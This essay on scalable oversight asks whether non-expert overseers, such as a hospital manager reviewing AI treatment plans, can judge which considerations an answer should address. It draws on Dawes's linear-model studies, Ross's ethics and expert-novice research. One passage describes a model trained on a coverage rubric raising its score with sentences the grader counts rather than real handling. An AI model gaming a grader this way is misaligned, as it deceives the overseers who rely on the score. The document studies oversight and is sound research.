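# Can overseers judge which considerations matter when they cannot judge the answer?

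## Judging an answer and judging what bears on it

People who supervise AI systems increasingly receive answers they cannot check. One response is to have them check whether an answer takes account of the things that ought to influence it. Suppose an AI system draws up a treatment plan for a patient, specifying a drug, dose and duration, and the plan goes to a hospital manager with no medical training. The manager cannot tell whether the plan is right, only that it should take account of the patient's kidneys, because they clear many drugs from the body, and the patient's other drugs, because drugs can interact. It is an open question whether judging what should influence a plan is reliably easier than judging the plan, and whether it is good enough for supervising an AI.

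The manager is the *overseer*, the person (or weaker AI) who must supervise a system that may know more than the overseer does. Kidney function and the other drugs are *considerations*, meaning facts, risks, values or factors that bear on which answer is right. Judging that kidney function bears on the plan, without judging the plan itself, is a *relevance judgment*. *Relevance-level oversight* means supervising an AI by whether its answer addresses the considerations that matter, not by whether the answer is right.

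### Answers that overseers cannot assess

Researchers call the wider problem scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman and colleagues, 2022) defines it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) presents this definition alongside an older one from 2016, in which the difficulty is making good use of limited human oversight. So an overseer can fall short because they lack knowledge or time.

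Time is already short in AI research. Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of its research and development work in August 2026. This means that Claude completed most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised, corrected and approved the work. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do all three without understanding the work. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

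In medicine, an overseer may lack the knowledge to judge an AI's answer. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors, questioning a simulated patient, ordering tests and debating the diagnosis. The Ukrainian article *Microsoft Says Its AI Surpasses Doctors' Diagnosis in Complex Cases* (Syzov, 2026) reports that the system was right in 83% of hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while generalist doctors working alone with reference materials were right in 36%. The study did not include the specialists and teams of doctors who usually handle such cases. Still, on those figures, a generalist who reviewed the system by working each case independently would disagree with it mostly where it was right. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, quotes the policy of the US Federation of State Medical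 Boards, which makes the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI", and asks whether physicians can still do the checking that this responsibility assumes.

The hospital manager is worse placed than any of these doctors. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe the oversight of a tool that reads head scans, and they have a senior radiologist audit its decisions. They also warn that poor arrangements create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for harm they have no real means of preventing. A manager who signs off plans after looking for the word "kidneys" could end up in that position.

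There is no sharp line between lacking the time to judge an answer and lacking the knowledge. The essay *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that the central case is one where people would understand any single action of an AI if they spent long enough on it, but cannot spend that long on every action. The manager could send one plan to a kidney specialist, though perhaps not two hundred a day. Relevance judgments might therefore be useful just because they save time, even where someone on site could judge the answer itself.

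### Where a machine can settle the matter

Mathematics has a way of checking answers that medicine lacks. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice, software does the checking. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about the prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

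A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. The volunteers relied on a formal statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several proof checkers accepted the result. Two of those checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

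None of this required anyone to follow the argument. A week after the release, Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that mathematicians were still struggling to understand the proof and had no explanatory paper to help them. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objected that nobody could reasonably claim to understand the document. That does not prevent an overseer from judging whether the theorem is true, if that is all they want to know.

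Even here, people still have to make sure that the formal statement is the one they meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to read such claims, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because in Lean the natural numbers include zero. It also reports that OpenAI released 290 results with Lean code, and that for around 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem at all. Reading the statement is usually easy for a mathematician who knows Lean, though some statements rest on thousands of lines of definitions. Lean can then check the proof, but the hospital manager has no such program to check the plan.

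*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes this difference as a spectrum from crisp tasks, where people can verify success and experts agree, to fuzzy ones, where the criteria are unclear and reasonable experts may differ. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, nearly anyone can tell whether a picture contains a bus. Others are hard to supervise, in that human judgment of the output is systematically flawed, so a person's approval does not show that the output is correct. A treatment plan is well towards the fuzzy end, because doctors disagree about plans, the outcome comes late, and one patient's recovery is weak evidence that the plan was good.

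One remedy that Bowkis and colleagues discuss is to break a hard task into parts that people can supervise more easily. Relevance-level oversight is a remedy of this type. It assumes that judging whether the kidneys matter is more like looking for the bus than like choosing the dose. But Bowkis and colleagues see no good solution yet for combining pieces of evidence that depend on one another. That problem applies here too, because someone still has to combine even a complete set of considerations to choose a dose.

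The *capability gap* is how far the AI's ability on a task exceeds the overseer's. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* measures it in Elo points, the chess rating scale, where the difference between two ratings predicts how often the stronger side wins. The gap varies by task, so the same manager may be far behind the AI on drug doses but not behind at all on the ward's staffing. Relevance-level oversight can help only if the gap is narrower for judging relevance than for judging the answer.

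### Six tasks

"Judging what matters" runs together six tasks, and a person may be good at one and hopeless at another.

| Task | What the hospital manager would have to do |
|---|---|
| Listing | Think of kidney function and other drugs unaided |
| Recognising | Confirm that heart rhythm is relevant when someone else brings it up |
| Giving the sign | Say whether weak kidneys count for or against this drug |
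| Giving the weight | Say how much they count |
| Noticing an omission | See that the plan, or the list, lacks something that bears on the case |
| Checking that the answer deals with a consideration | Tell a plan that fits the dose to the kidneys from one that only mentions them |

Recognising relevant considerations looks much easier than listing them. A manager who would never have thought of heart rhythm can agree that it matters once told that some antibiotics disturb it. But the manager is then relying on someone else's explanation, perhaps the AI's own, and might agree just as readily with the false claim that the patient's blood type affects the choice of antibiotic.

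The *sign* of a consideration is whether it counts for or against an answer, and laypeople can guess it wrong. Doctors prescribe ACE inhibitors, a class of blood-pressure drug, partly to slow certain kidney diseases, though a layperson might assume that weak kidneys are a reason against any drug. The *weight* of a consideration is how much it counts. Severe kidney failure rules out metformin, a common diabetes drug, but a mild decline in kidney function does not. A manager could know that kidney function matters to both prescriptions and still get both wrong.

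A consideration can be missing from the plan or from the manager's own list. If the list includes kidney function and the plan doesn't mention it, the manager can find the gap with little more than careful reading. But if the list itself leaves out heart rhythm, the manager has nothing to compare it with and has to recall the missing item. This is the same task as writing the list, but harder, because a list that looks complete gives the manager no reason to keep searching.

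The last row of the table is a difficult case. A plan can contain the sentence "renal function reviewed" and prescribe the full dose. The full dose may be correct for this drug, or the sentence may have been included without renal function affecting the decision. To find out, the manager needs to know something about the drug, so judging relevance starts to become judging the answer.

Some uses of relevance-level oversight require only some of the six tasks. The simplest is an *omission check*, a test that flags an answer for leaving out a relevant consideration. The overseer needs a list of considerations, which may come from someone else, the ability to recognise that they are relevant, and some way to tell whether the answer deals with each. An omission check can be done without weights and, at its crudest, without signs. Comparing two plans that neglect different things requires knowing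 the weights, and deciding whether a plan handles the kidneys properly usually requires knowing the sign. To approve a plan, the overseer would need to do all six tasks tolerably well, and a manager who could do that would have most of a doctor's expertise.

### Two senses of "sound", and what a score does

A check is *sound for rejection* if an overseer can trust that what it rejects is flawed, and *sound for approval* if an overseer can trust that what it passes is good. A check can have either property without the other. Suppose 20 of 100 treatment plans are bad, and an omission check flags five plans for ignoring the kidneys. If all five are bad, the check is sound for rejection. But 15 of the 95 plans it passes are also bad, so a plan that passes has an 84% chance of being good, compared with 80% for an unchecked plan.

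If a Lean checker accepts a proof, the theorem holds, but a theorem whose proof it rejects may still be true, and the proof may need only one step repaired. This omission check gives no such guarantee when it accepts a plan, and its rejections aren't automatically sound either. For example, a plan may leave out kidney function because its drug is cleared by the liver, and a manager who flags that omission would be rejecting a good plan.

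Checks of this kind often use a *rubric*, a list of criteria, often weighted, that a person or a model applies to an answer one by one. *Coverage* is the share of the listed considerations or criteria that the answer satisfies. Suppose a rubric gives five points for fitting the dose to the patient's kidney function, five for avoiding interactions with their other drugs, and one for respecting their wish to take a single tablet a day. A plan that meets the first two criteria and a plan that meets the first and last both have a coverage of two thirds, but the first plan scores 10 points out of 11 and the second scores 6. Whoever wrote the rubric has already decided how much each criterion matters, even if they gave every criterion the same number of points.

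An overseer can use such a score to inspect finished answers, or a developer can train a model on it. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many answers, a grader scores each one, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. This favours whatever raises the score, so if the score measures coverage, a model can raise it by handling the kidneys better or by writing sentences that the grader counts as handling them.

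### Three views

One view is that people mostly know what matters but combine it badly, as the psychologist Robyn Dawes held of experts. If so, an overseer can supply useful considerations even when their verdict is unreliable. Another view is that knowing what matters is the hard part of expertise, so a manager who cannot judge a plan will also miss the considerations that decide it. A more modest view is that overseers can use judgments of relevance to reject an answer but not to approve one, just as a court can strike down an agency's decision for ignoring an important factor without ruling on what the agency should have decided.

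They differ first on whose knowledge is in question. Dawes's claim was about experts, and the manager is not an expert. If untrained people can recognise considerations but not list them, the optimistic view works only if a trustworthy source supplies the list and people notice when that source has left something out. The court-like position requires only a short list, provided that an answer that ignores any item on it really is defective.

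People also disagree about how much addressing the considerations improves an answer. If the hard part is finding them, an answer that covers a good list should tend to be better. If the hard part is judging whether each one counts for or against a plan, and how much, then two plans can cover the same considerations and one can help while the other does serious harm. This disagreement matters more once training is involved, because coverage may be loosely correlated with quality in answers written without the list in mind, but stop being so once a model learns to satisfy the list.

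The size of the capability gap matters to all three. A weak system may well leave out the kidneys, and a manager can catch the omission. A much stronger system would seldom leave out anything a layperson could name, and its remaining mistakes would more likely be in how it weighs considerations, or involve considerations the manager has never heard of. An omission check could then still give sound grounds for rejecting an answer, but hardly ever find an answer to reject.

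## The view that people know what matters but combine it badly

If people go wrong mainly in combining considerations, an overseer could name the considerations, say which way each one counts, and use a simple rule to combine them. The philosopher W. D. Ross held a similar view about moral questions. Dawes and other psychologists tested a version of it on predictions, which they could compare with what later happened.

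### Ross on duties and verdicts

Ross (1930) argues in *The Right and the Good* that several different things make an act right. Having made a promise is a reason to keep it, having wronged someone is a reason to make amends, and having accepted a kindness is a reason to return it. His list also includes justice, doing good to others, improving oneself and not injuring anyone. He calls these prima facie duties, meaning that each would settle what to do if nothing else were at stake. Suppose someone has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose and comes across an accident on the way. They have a duty to keep the promise and a duty to help the victims, and they have to judge which is more pressing.

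Ross thinks people know their general duties but have only opinions about which particular acts are right. He considers it self-evident that having promised to do something counts in favour of doing it. Like an axiom of arithmetic, this needs no proof, because a mature person who thinks about it sees that it is true. Judgments about particular cases have "none of the certainty" of these principles. A single feature of an act is enough to create a prima facie duty, so a person can be sure of the duty while knowing little else about the act. Whether the act is right depends on all its morally significant features together. Ross compares this to judging a poem: a reader can see particular beauties and defects but can't deduce from them how good the whole poem is. He says that duties to keep promises, make reparation and show gratitude usually weigh heavily, but he offers no other general rule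 for weighing duties and calls the final judgment "highly fallible".

So Ross thinks people can recognise considerations and tell whether each counts for or against an act, but he doubts their grasp of the weights. He also thinks a consideration always counts in the same direction, which the philosopher Jonathan Dancy later denied. For Ross, a broken promise counts against an act even when breaking it was right, so the person still owes the friend something. But he offers his list of considerations "without claiming completeness or finality", and he concedes that any act will probably affect many people in ways that give it a rightness or wrongness "of which we know nothing".

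Ross draws too sharp a contrast between our certainty about duties and our uncertainty about what to do in particular cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) points out that he lists justice as a duty, then reclassifies it as a good to promote, then seems to treat it as a duty again. It adds that some verdicts look as certain as any duty. Hardly anyone would hesitate to miss an appointment with a student to pull a drowning child out of a pond. Ross's claim is more plausible for hard cases, where serious considerations conflict, but those are also the cases where an overseer most needs help.

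The argument is harder to apply outside ethics. Ross treats the moral convictions of thoughtful, educated people as the data of ethics, but he says it would be a mistake to base a natural science on what such people think before they have studied the subject. A hospital manager may know, in Ross's sense, that a patient's wishes count, but could not learn by reflection alone that the kidneys clear many drugs.

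### People against formulas

Dawes made a similar empirical claim in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), writing that people, and especially experts, are "much better at selecting and coding information than they are at integrating it". Selecting means choosing which facts to look at, coding means turning each fact into a score with a clear direction, such as from mild to severe, and integrating means combining the scores into a verdict. Dawes gives the example of two applicants to graduate school, one with a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, the other with 680 and 3.7. Most people agree that both numbers matter and that a strength in one can make up for a weakness in the other, but few have any idea how many test points a given difference in grades should be worth.

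Psychologists test this by giving a person and a formula the same *cues*, the facts on which to base a prediction, and checking both sets of predictions against the outcomes. The formula is linear: it multiplies each cue by a weight and adds up the results. Usually a statistician fits the weights to past outcomes. Dawes studied what he called improper models, whose weights come from somewhere else. He standardised the cues, measuring each one's distance from its average relative to how much it varies, and then tried equal weights and random ones. In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes (1972) describes how an assistant drew a random number for each cue, dropped any minus sign, and used the result as its weight. The assistant built 10,000 such formulas for each set of data. The only expertise in these formulas was the choice of cues and the sign of each.

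The table gives the correlation between predictions and outcomes in the five studies that Dawes reports. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one.

| What was predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights, right signs | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Graduate marks, Illinois judges | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
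| Graduate marks, Oregon judges | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Later faculty ratings | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
| Value of ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | – |

In the first study, 29 clinical psychologists used 11 personality test scores to predict whether doctors had diagnosed each of 861 patients as psychotic or neurotic. Weighting the scores equally was only slightly more accurate than the average psychologist, and fitted weights were much more accurate than either.

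The next two studies used the same 90 psychology students at the University of Illinois. Other graduate students, 80 at Illinois and 41 at the University of Oregon, predicted the 90 students' first-year marks from ten facts, including test scores, college grades and ratings by their peers. Predictions using equal weights had a correlation of .60 with the actual marks, which made them much more accurate than both groups of judges. They also beat predictions using weights fitted to outcomes, because 90 students are too few to estimate ten weights reliably. Dawes says fitted weights need about 15 or 20 cases per fact before they do better than equal ones.

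The fourth study covered students admitted to Oregon's psychology department. The admissions committee's ratings correlated .19 with the ratings faculty later gave the same students. An equally weighted sum of test score, grades and the selectivity of the student's college correlated .48 with the faculty ratings, and even sums with random weights correlated .39 on average. The committee's correlation is uncertain because it is based on only 23 of the 111 students.

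In the last study, people in a laboratory learned to estimate the value of ellipses from their size, shape and greyness, and heard the right answer after every attempt. The experimenters had set the value by multiplying the three properties in pairs and adding the products. A plain sum of the three properties still correlated .97 with the value.

Except for those about the ellipses, none of these predictions is very accurate. A correlation of .48 accounts for about 23% of the variation in faculty ratings, compared with 4% for the committee's .19. Dawes's reply to a dean who thought such figures worthless was that there may be no better method, because careers depend so much on chance. That is fair, but an overseer who used such a score to check an AI's answer would still be relying on weak evidence.

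### What goes wrong in the combining

The "models of the judges" in the table come from a method that *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) tested on the 29 clinical psychologists. Goldberg fitted a formula to each psychologist's verdicts, without using the true diagnoses, and then used the formula in place of the psychologist. The formula keeps the judge's usual weighting and removes the effects of boredom, fatigue and distraction. It was more accurate than the psychologist it was built from in 86% of cases. When Goldberg built the formulas from a seventh of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate 79% of the time.

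Dawes at first explained such results by saying that a formula extracts the valid principles that a judge follows inconsistently. Random weights then turned out to predict about as well as the judges' own, and in 1972 he wrote, "I was wrong." If random weights predict as well as an expert's, the expert's skill can't lie in the weights.

Goldberg's equations show how much each kind of error reduced the psychologists' accuracy. Apart from a small term for nonlinear judgment, a judge's correlation with the outcome is the product of three numbers. The first is the highest correlation that any linear formula can reach with these cues, which was .46. The second is how closely the judge's implicit weighting agrees with the best weighting, which averaged .68. The third is how well a linear formula reproduces the judge's own verdicts, which averaged .77 and would be lower for a more erratic judge.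 The product is .24, and the nonlinear term adds about .05. A formula that applied the judge's own weights with perfect consistency would raise the .77 to 1 and drop the nonlinear term, which gives .31. The best weights would have given .46, so poor weighting reduced these psychologists' accuracy far more than inconsistency did.

Goldberg also reports a formula that adds three of the 11 test scores, subtracts two others and ignores the rest. It gives all five equal weight and reached .44, which recovered nearly everything that equal weights on all 11 had lost. That loss can therefore be squared with the idea that weights hardly matter, as long as the right scores are used with the right signs. This fits a line that Dawes quotes from his 1974 paper with Bernard Corrigan: "the whole trick is to know what variables to look at", after which one only has to add. But Goldberg had worked out the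 formula from patients whose diagnoses he knew, and the psychologists, who did not know the diagnoses, had not found it.

A simpler remedy for inconsistency is to average several people's verdicts. When Goldberg averaged the verdicts of all 29 psychologists on each patient, the average correlated .35 with the diagnosis, slightly better than equal weights on all 11 scores, and a model of the average did no better. A group of overseers with some grasp of the subject might therefore do as well by pooling their verdicts as by listing considerations, though pooling can't correct an error that they all share.

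Dawes thought a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn best showed the difference between knowing what to look for and integrating it. Pathologists examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer from which all of them died. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, add that the pathologists rated each slide on nine features they considered relevant, then gave an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings barely correlated with how long the patients lived, and some correlations were in the wrong direction. A formula built from the nine feature ratings did predict survival modestly, so the pathologists had noticed useful information in the slides that their overall ratings failed to capture.

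Einhorn's study is better evidence than the table that people can select considerations, because the pathologists chose the features themselves. It is weaker evidence about what an overseer could do with those considerations. Einhorn fitted the formula to survival times, so nobody could have built it without knowing when the patients had died. The pathologists rated severity, which is not quite the same as forecasting survival, and this mismatch may explain some of the gap.

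Later research mostly points the same way. Dawes and colleagues list ten areas in which statistical prediction beat experts, including bankruptcy, violence, heart attacks and success in military training. They count close to 140 comparisons, of which barely half a dozen favoured the expert even weakly. In one comparison, Pennsylvania parole interviewers in 1977 and 1978 rated prisoners' prospects and their risk of committing further crimes. None of these ratings correlated more than .06 with whether the prisoner failed on parole over the next year. A formula using type of offence, number of convictions and recent breaches of prison rules correlated .22 with failure. The interviewers had background facts like these, and their ratings partly reflected them.

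The exceptions were mostly medical cases in which the doctors had examined the patient, while the formula had only the recorded data. Dawes and colleagues suggest that the doctors did better because they noticed more, and that a formula given the same observations might have done as well. They also report that people who see a formula's prediction and may adjust it tend to do worse than the formula alone, though researchers had tested this in only a few settings. An overseer who used such a score would have to resist overruling it when the result felt wrong.

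### Why equal weights work

Dawes explains mathematically in a footnote why equal weights succeed. A simplified version of his explanation shows which of an overseer's mistakes matter most.

Suppose there are M cues, each standardised to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Each correlates r with the outcome, also standardised, and ρ with each of the other cues. Now add the cues up. For standardised variables the covariance is the same as the correlation, so the covariance of the sum with the outcome is r counted M times, or Mr. The variance of the sum is 1 for each cue, which makes M, plus ρ for each of the M(M − 1) ordered pairs of different cues. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviation of the sum gives the correlation of the sum with the outcome:

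Mr / √(M + M(M − 1)ρ)

With four cues, r = .3 and ρ = .2, the correlation between the sum of the cues and the outcome is 1.2/√6.4, or .47. Any one cue alone would give .30. The sum does better because what the cues share about the outcome adds up, while their separate errors partly cancel. We can calculate the effect of various mistakes in the same way.

| How the overseer adds up the considerations | Correlation with the outcome |
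|---|---|
| All four, equal weights | .47 |
| Two of the four given double weight | .46 |
| One of the four left out | .44 |
| An irrelevant fifth added | .44 |
| One counted with the wrong sign | .30 |
| Two counted with the wrong sign | 0 |

Wrong weights do almost no harm here. Leaving out a consideration does little harm, and so does including an irrelevant one, such as the patient's blood type. Giving a consideration the wrong sign is much worse, because it then cancels one of the good ones, and the four together predict no better than any one of them would alone.

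Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, tried to set a general limit on the loss from ignoring weights. He took k uncorrelated cues whose true weights could fall anywhere between .25 and .75, gave them all a weight of .5, and calculated an expected loss of k/96 of the variance in the outcome. The integral in his proof omits a factor of two, so the loss should be k/48, which is still small at about 6% of the variance for three cues. Wainer also says that anyone who doesn't know whether a cue counts for or against an outcome should leave it out, and this condition matters more for an overseer.

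These results hold only if no single consideration dominates. Suppose instead that one of the four cues correlates .6 with the outcome and the other three .2 each. The equally weighted sum still correlates .47 with the outcome, but the strong cue alone correlates .60, so adding the other three with equal weight makes the judgment less accurate. If the overseer leaves out the strong cue, the correlation drops to .29. Treatment plans sometimes have a dominant consideration like this. Severe kidney failure rules out metformin however well the plan does on everything else, and a score that averages it with convenience and cost would hide the problem.

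### Where nobody can measure the outcome

In all the studies so far, someone eventually learned the right answer. An overseer may never learn it, or may learn it too late. Dawes argues that improper models are useful in this situation because nobody needs outcomes to set the weights. His example is a graduate school that wants to admit people who will fulfil themselves professionally. Nobody has a good definition of that, and nobody could observe it until 20 years after the students had finished. Still, Dawes thinks it very probably goes with intelligence, past achievement and an "ability to snow one's colleagues". Test scores, grades and letters of recommendation are rough measures of these, and an admissions committee can standardise them and add them up. Wainer agrees that equal weights work without a measurable outcome, and Goldberg proposed his models of judges specifically for such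 settings.

The derivation doesn't require anyone to observe the outcome. If the cues correlate with it and the signs are right, the sum will correlate with it too, but it is hard to know whether those conditions hold. Goldberg could test his method only where he had the true diagnoses, and he assumes it would work as well elsewhere. But psychologists and loan officers sometimes find out how their cases ended, and can learn from that which facts matter. Where nobody ever sees the outcome, people have less chance to learn the signs, and they couldn't find out that they had one backwards.

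A decision by the city of Denver comes closest to the overseer's position. In 1974 the police department wanted to replace its round-nosed bullets with hollow-point ones, which it said were better at stopping a person from shooting back. The American Civil Liberties Union and minority groups objected that hollow-point bullets caused far worse injuries. Both sides brought in ballistics experts and argued for or against particular bullets. The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman separated what a bullet should do from what each bullet does. Policymakers named three considerations: stopping a person from firing back, the risk of serious injury, and the risk to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on each. Since the policymakers couldn't agree on weights, Hammond and Adelman weighted the three equally. They found a bullet that was better than the standard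 one at stopping people and less likely to injure them than either the standard bullet or the one the police had recommended. The city council and the other parties accepted it.

Here people who could not judge bullets could say what mattered about them, and that was enough to reach a decision. But several features of the case made it easier than supervising an AI. Dawes notes that all but eight bullets were beaten by some other bullet on both stopping power and harm, so any weights would have picked one of those eight. The risk of injury and the risk to bystanders were also almost the same thing, so "equal" weights in practice counted harm about twice as much as stopping power. Any rubric that adds up points will likewise double-count a concern it lists under two names. And the council could rely on ballistics experts for the ratings, whereas a hospital manager who asked an AI to rate its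 own treatment plan on each consideration would be trusting the system that the ratings were supposed to check.

It also helped that the council was choosing among alternatives. Critics objected to Dawes's use of correlations because they don't reflect how serious particular mistakes are. He replied that most social decisions involve picking the best option from a set, so what matters is ranking the options correctly. The same is true for an overseer comparing two plans, but one who has to accept or refuse a single plan needs to know what score is high enough, and a correlation doesn't provide that threshold.

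Dawes and colleagues report that Oregon could have used low scores on a formula to screen out 55% of the applicants whom its committee considered and rejected, without losing anyone the committee accepted. This shows only that the formula agreed with the committee, whose own ratings had predicted very little.

### What the overseer would have to bring

According to Dawes, a linear formula works well only if its cues meet a condition called conditional monotonicity, which means that a higher value on each cue goes with a higher value on the outcome, whatever the values of the other cues. If a cue counts against the outcome, one can reverse its scale. The condition is the statistical counterpart of Ross's fixed signs. It holds well enough for graduate admissions, where a better test score is a good sign whatever an applicant's grades are. The condition also allows curved relationships between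 cues and outcome. Dawes's 1972 paper reports simulations in which linear formulas closely approximated curved relationships that met the condition, and it shows that measurement errors in the cues tend to straighten the curves further.

The condition often fails in medicine. As the ACE inhibitor example showed, weak kidneys can count for a drug as well as against one. Two drugs may each be safe alone but dangerous together. Raising a dose helps up to a point and then does harm. Dawes's remedy for the last problem is to recode the cue so that it measures worth instead of raw quantity, for example by using the dose's distance from the ideal. The manager could likewise replace "kidney function" with "the dose suits the patient's kidneys", which always counts in a plan's favour, but the manager would then be back to judging the dose.

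The evidence is of little help with this step, because skilled people or standard tests had usually done the coding already. The psychologists worked from test scores, the students worked from grades, and ballistics experts did the rating in Denver. Einhorn's pathologists did their own coding, but they were trained to read biopsies. Dawes and colleagues concede that it isn't always clear where coding ends and integrating begins. A judgment that "this plan deals adequately with the kidneys" looks like coding, but it may already combine the drug, the dose and the patient's age.

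The studies also provide less evidence about how well people select considerations than about how well they combine them. Comparisons of experts with formulas usually require both to use the same information. This is fair, but it fixes the list of considerations in advance, so the result can show only that people combine a given list badly. In the studies of graduate marks, researchers had picked ten facts that predict academic success. Random weights did well because the facts were good and the weights had the right signs, and the judges had chosen neither. Einhorn's pathologists did choose their nine features. Bank loan officers in a 1976 study also chose their information, asking for five financial ratios before predicting which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. They were right 74% of the time, compared with about 78% for linear formulas, so they seem to have known what to ask for and lost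 only a little accuracy in combining it.

Laypeople, like these professionals, can choose good cues, at least in matters they know from everyday life. Dawes predicted whether couples were happy by subtracting how often they argued from how often they made love. In one study, only two of 30 happy couples argued more often than they made love, while all 12 unhappy couples did. Thinking of those two cues takes no formal training. But Harford (2026) points out in *The surprising power of simple predictions* that the choice of variables already reflects some expertise, and that Dawes would have done badly with an irrelevant variable such as the average monthly rainfall in Nigeria. A manager choosing what to look for in a drug plan has much less everyday experience to draw on.

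Dawes wrote that knowing what to look for is "the special expertise people have", and gave chess as an example. A grandmaster considers no more moves than a lesser expert does, but knows which ones to look at. If treatment plans are like chess positions, an untrained overseer doesn't know which considerations to look at.

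## The view that knowing what matters is the hard part

Dawes's chess example also supports the opposite view, that relevance-level oversight requires a skill that untrained people lack. A hospital manager who can't judge a treatment plan would miss the considerations that decide it and accept others that have no bearing on it. Someone who holds this view can still agree with Dawes that people combine considerations badly, because his studies rarely tested whether people can choose the right ones.

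Support for this view comes partly from comparisons of experts with novices and partly from puzzles in which ordinary people dismiss information that matters. There is also a philosophical argument that whether a consideration counts, and in which direction, can depend on everything else about the case. If so, a person might have to judge the case to know which considerations bear on it.

### What experts see in a problem

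Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, asked eight advanced doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates to sort 24 textbook problems by how they would solve them. The undergraduates had just finished a semester of mechanics. The participants had no pencil or paper, so they had to classify each problem without solving it, which is close to a relevance judgment.

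The undergraduates and doctoral students made about the same number of piles, and each group's piles changed little when it repeated the task. But the undergraduates sorted the problems by the objects in them, such as blocks on inclined planes, springs, or things that rotate. The doctoral students sorted them by the physical law that would solve them, such as conservation of energy or Newton's second law, even if the problems in a pile had no objects in common. Of the 20 categories that came up more than once, the groups shared only five.

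Chi and colleagues then used 20 new problems in which the objects and the laws varied separately. One undergraduate labeled a pile "Conservation of Energy" because it held two problems with energy terms in their wording, though the main law in both was conservation of momentum. A physics professor sorted all but one of the 20 by the expected law. A fourth-year student fell in between, sorting by law but separating force problems with springs from those with pulleys. Only a handful of people took part, but the results match the first experiment.

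In another experiment, two physicists and two students with top marks in mechanics said which features of each problem had suggested their approach. The students named things mentioned in the text, such as friction and gravity. The physicists named things they had worked out, such as a "before and after situation" or the absence of external forces. The only feature both groups named was a spring.

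One finding in the same paper is more encouraging for an overseer. Eight novices and eight graduate students circled the words that helped them judge how hard a problem was. The graduate students nearly always chose words that the novices also chose, but the novices circled more. When asked about inclined planes, the undergraduate who had made the "Conservation of Energy" pile mentioned several conditions, such as the block being at rest, but didn't say what to do about them. Chi and colleagues conclude that he knew which cues were relevant but not how to use them, which is almost exactly what Dawes would have expected.

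So novices could pick out the right words and still miss what they implied. Whether that counts as knowing what matters depends on how specifically we describe a consideration. The manager can recognise "kidney function" as a consideration, but the one that changes the dose is that "this drug builds up in the body when the kidneys are slow". These novices had passed a physics course, so the manager is probably worse off than they were.

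The difference between experts and novices is a matter of degree. In *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre found that experts mostly relied on the underlying structure when judging whether two problems had similar solutions, but surface similarities clearly made their judgments worse.

Experts may also have an unusually large advantage in physics. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, points out that decision researchers have mainly studied experts on human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive psychologists have mainly studied experts in static domains such as physics. He thinks this explains why the two groups of researchers reached such different conclusions about experts. It may also explain some of the conflict between Dawes and Chi. Graduate admissions has no law comparable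 to Newton's second law, so an admissions committee has less of a knowledge advantage over laypeople than physicists do. Medicine includes both kinds of problem, since how the body clears a drug is well understood but it is hard to predict whether a patient will keep taking it.

In another paper from the same year, Shanteau argued that experts differ from novices in their ability to tell diagnostic information from irrelevant information, and not necessarily in how much information they use. Other studies support this. In *The moderating effects of problem characteristics*, experts working on a complex, fairly ill-structured problem chose fewer but more diagnostic pieces of information than novices did, and made more accurate judgments. Lebsack (2001), in *The Effects of Expertise and Information Relevance on Information Search Strategy*, found that experts in a hiring task searched less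 when some of the information was irrelevant, while novices searched just as much.

People with some experience of a task can still be swayed by irrelevant information. Gaeth and Shanteau (1984), in *Reducing the influence of irrelevant information on experienced decision makers*, found this in 12 students who had experience of judging soil. Lectures on the problem barely helped, but interactive training reduced the influence of irrelevant information and made the students' judgments more accurate. The training still seemed to be working when the researchers retested five of the students more than a year later. Yates, McDaniel and Brown suggest that a little training can even do harm. They proposed that graduate finance students forecasting stock prices would respond to many irrelevant cues that undergraduates ignore, which might explain why naive forecasters sometimes do better than sophisticated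 ones.

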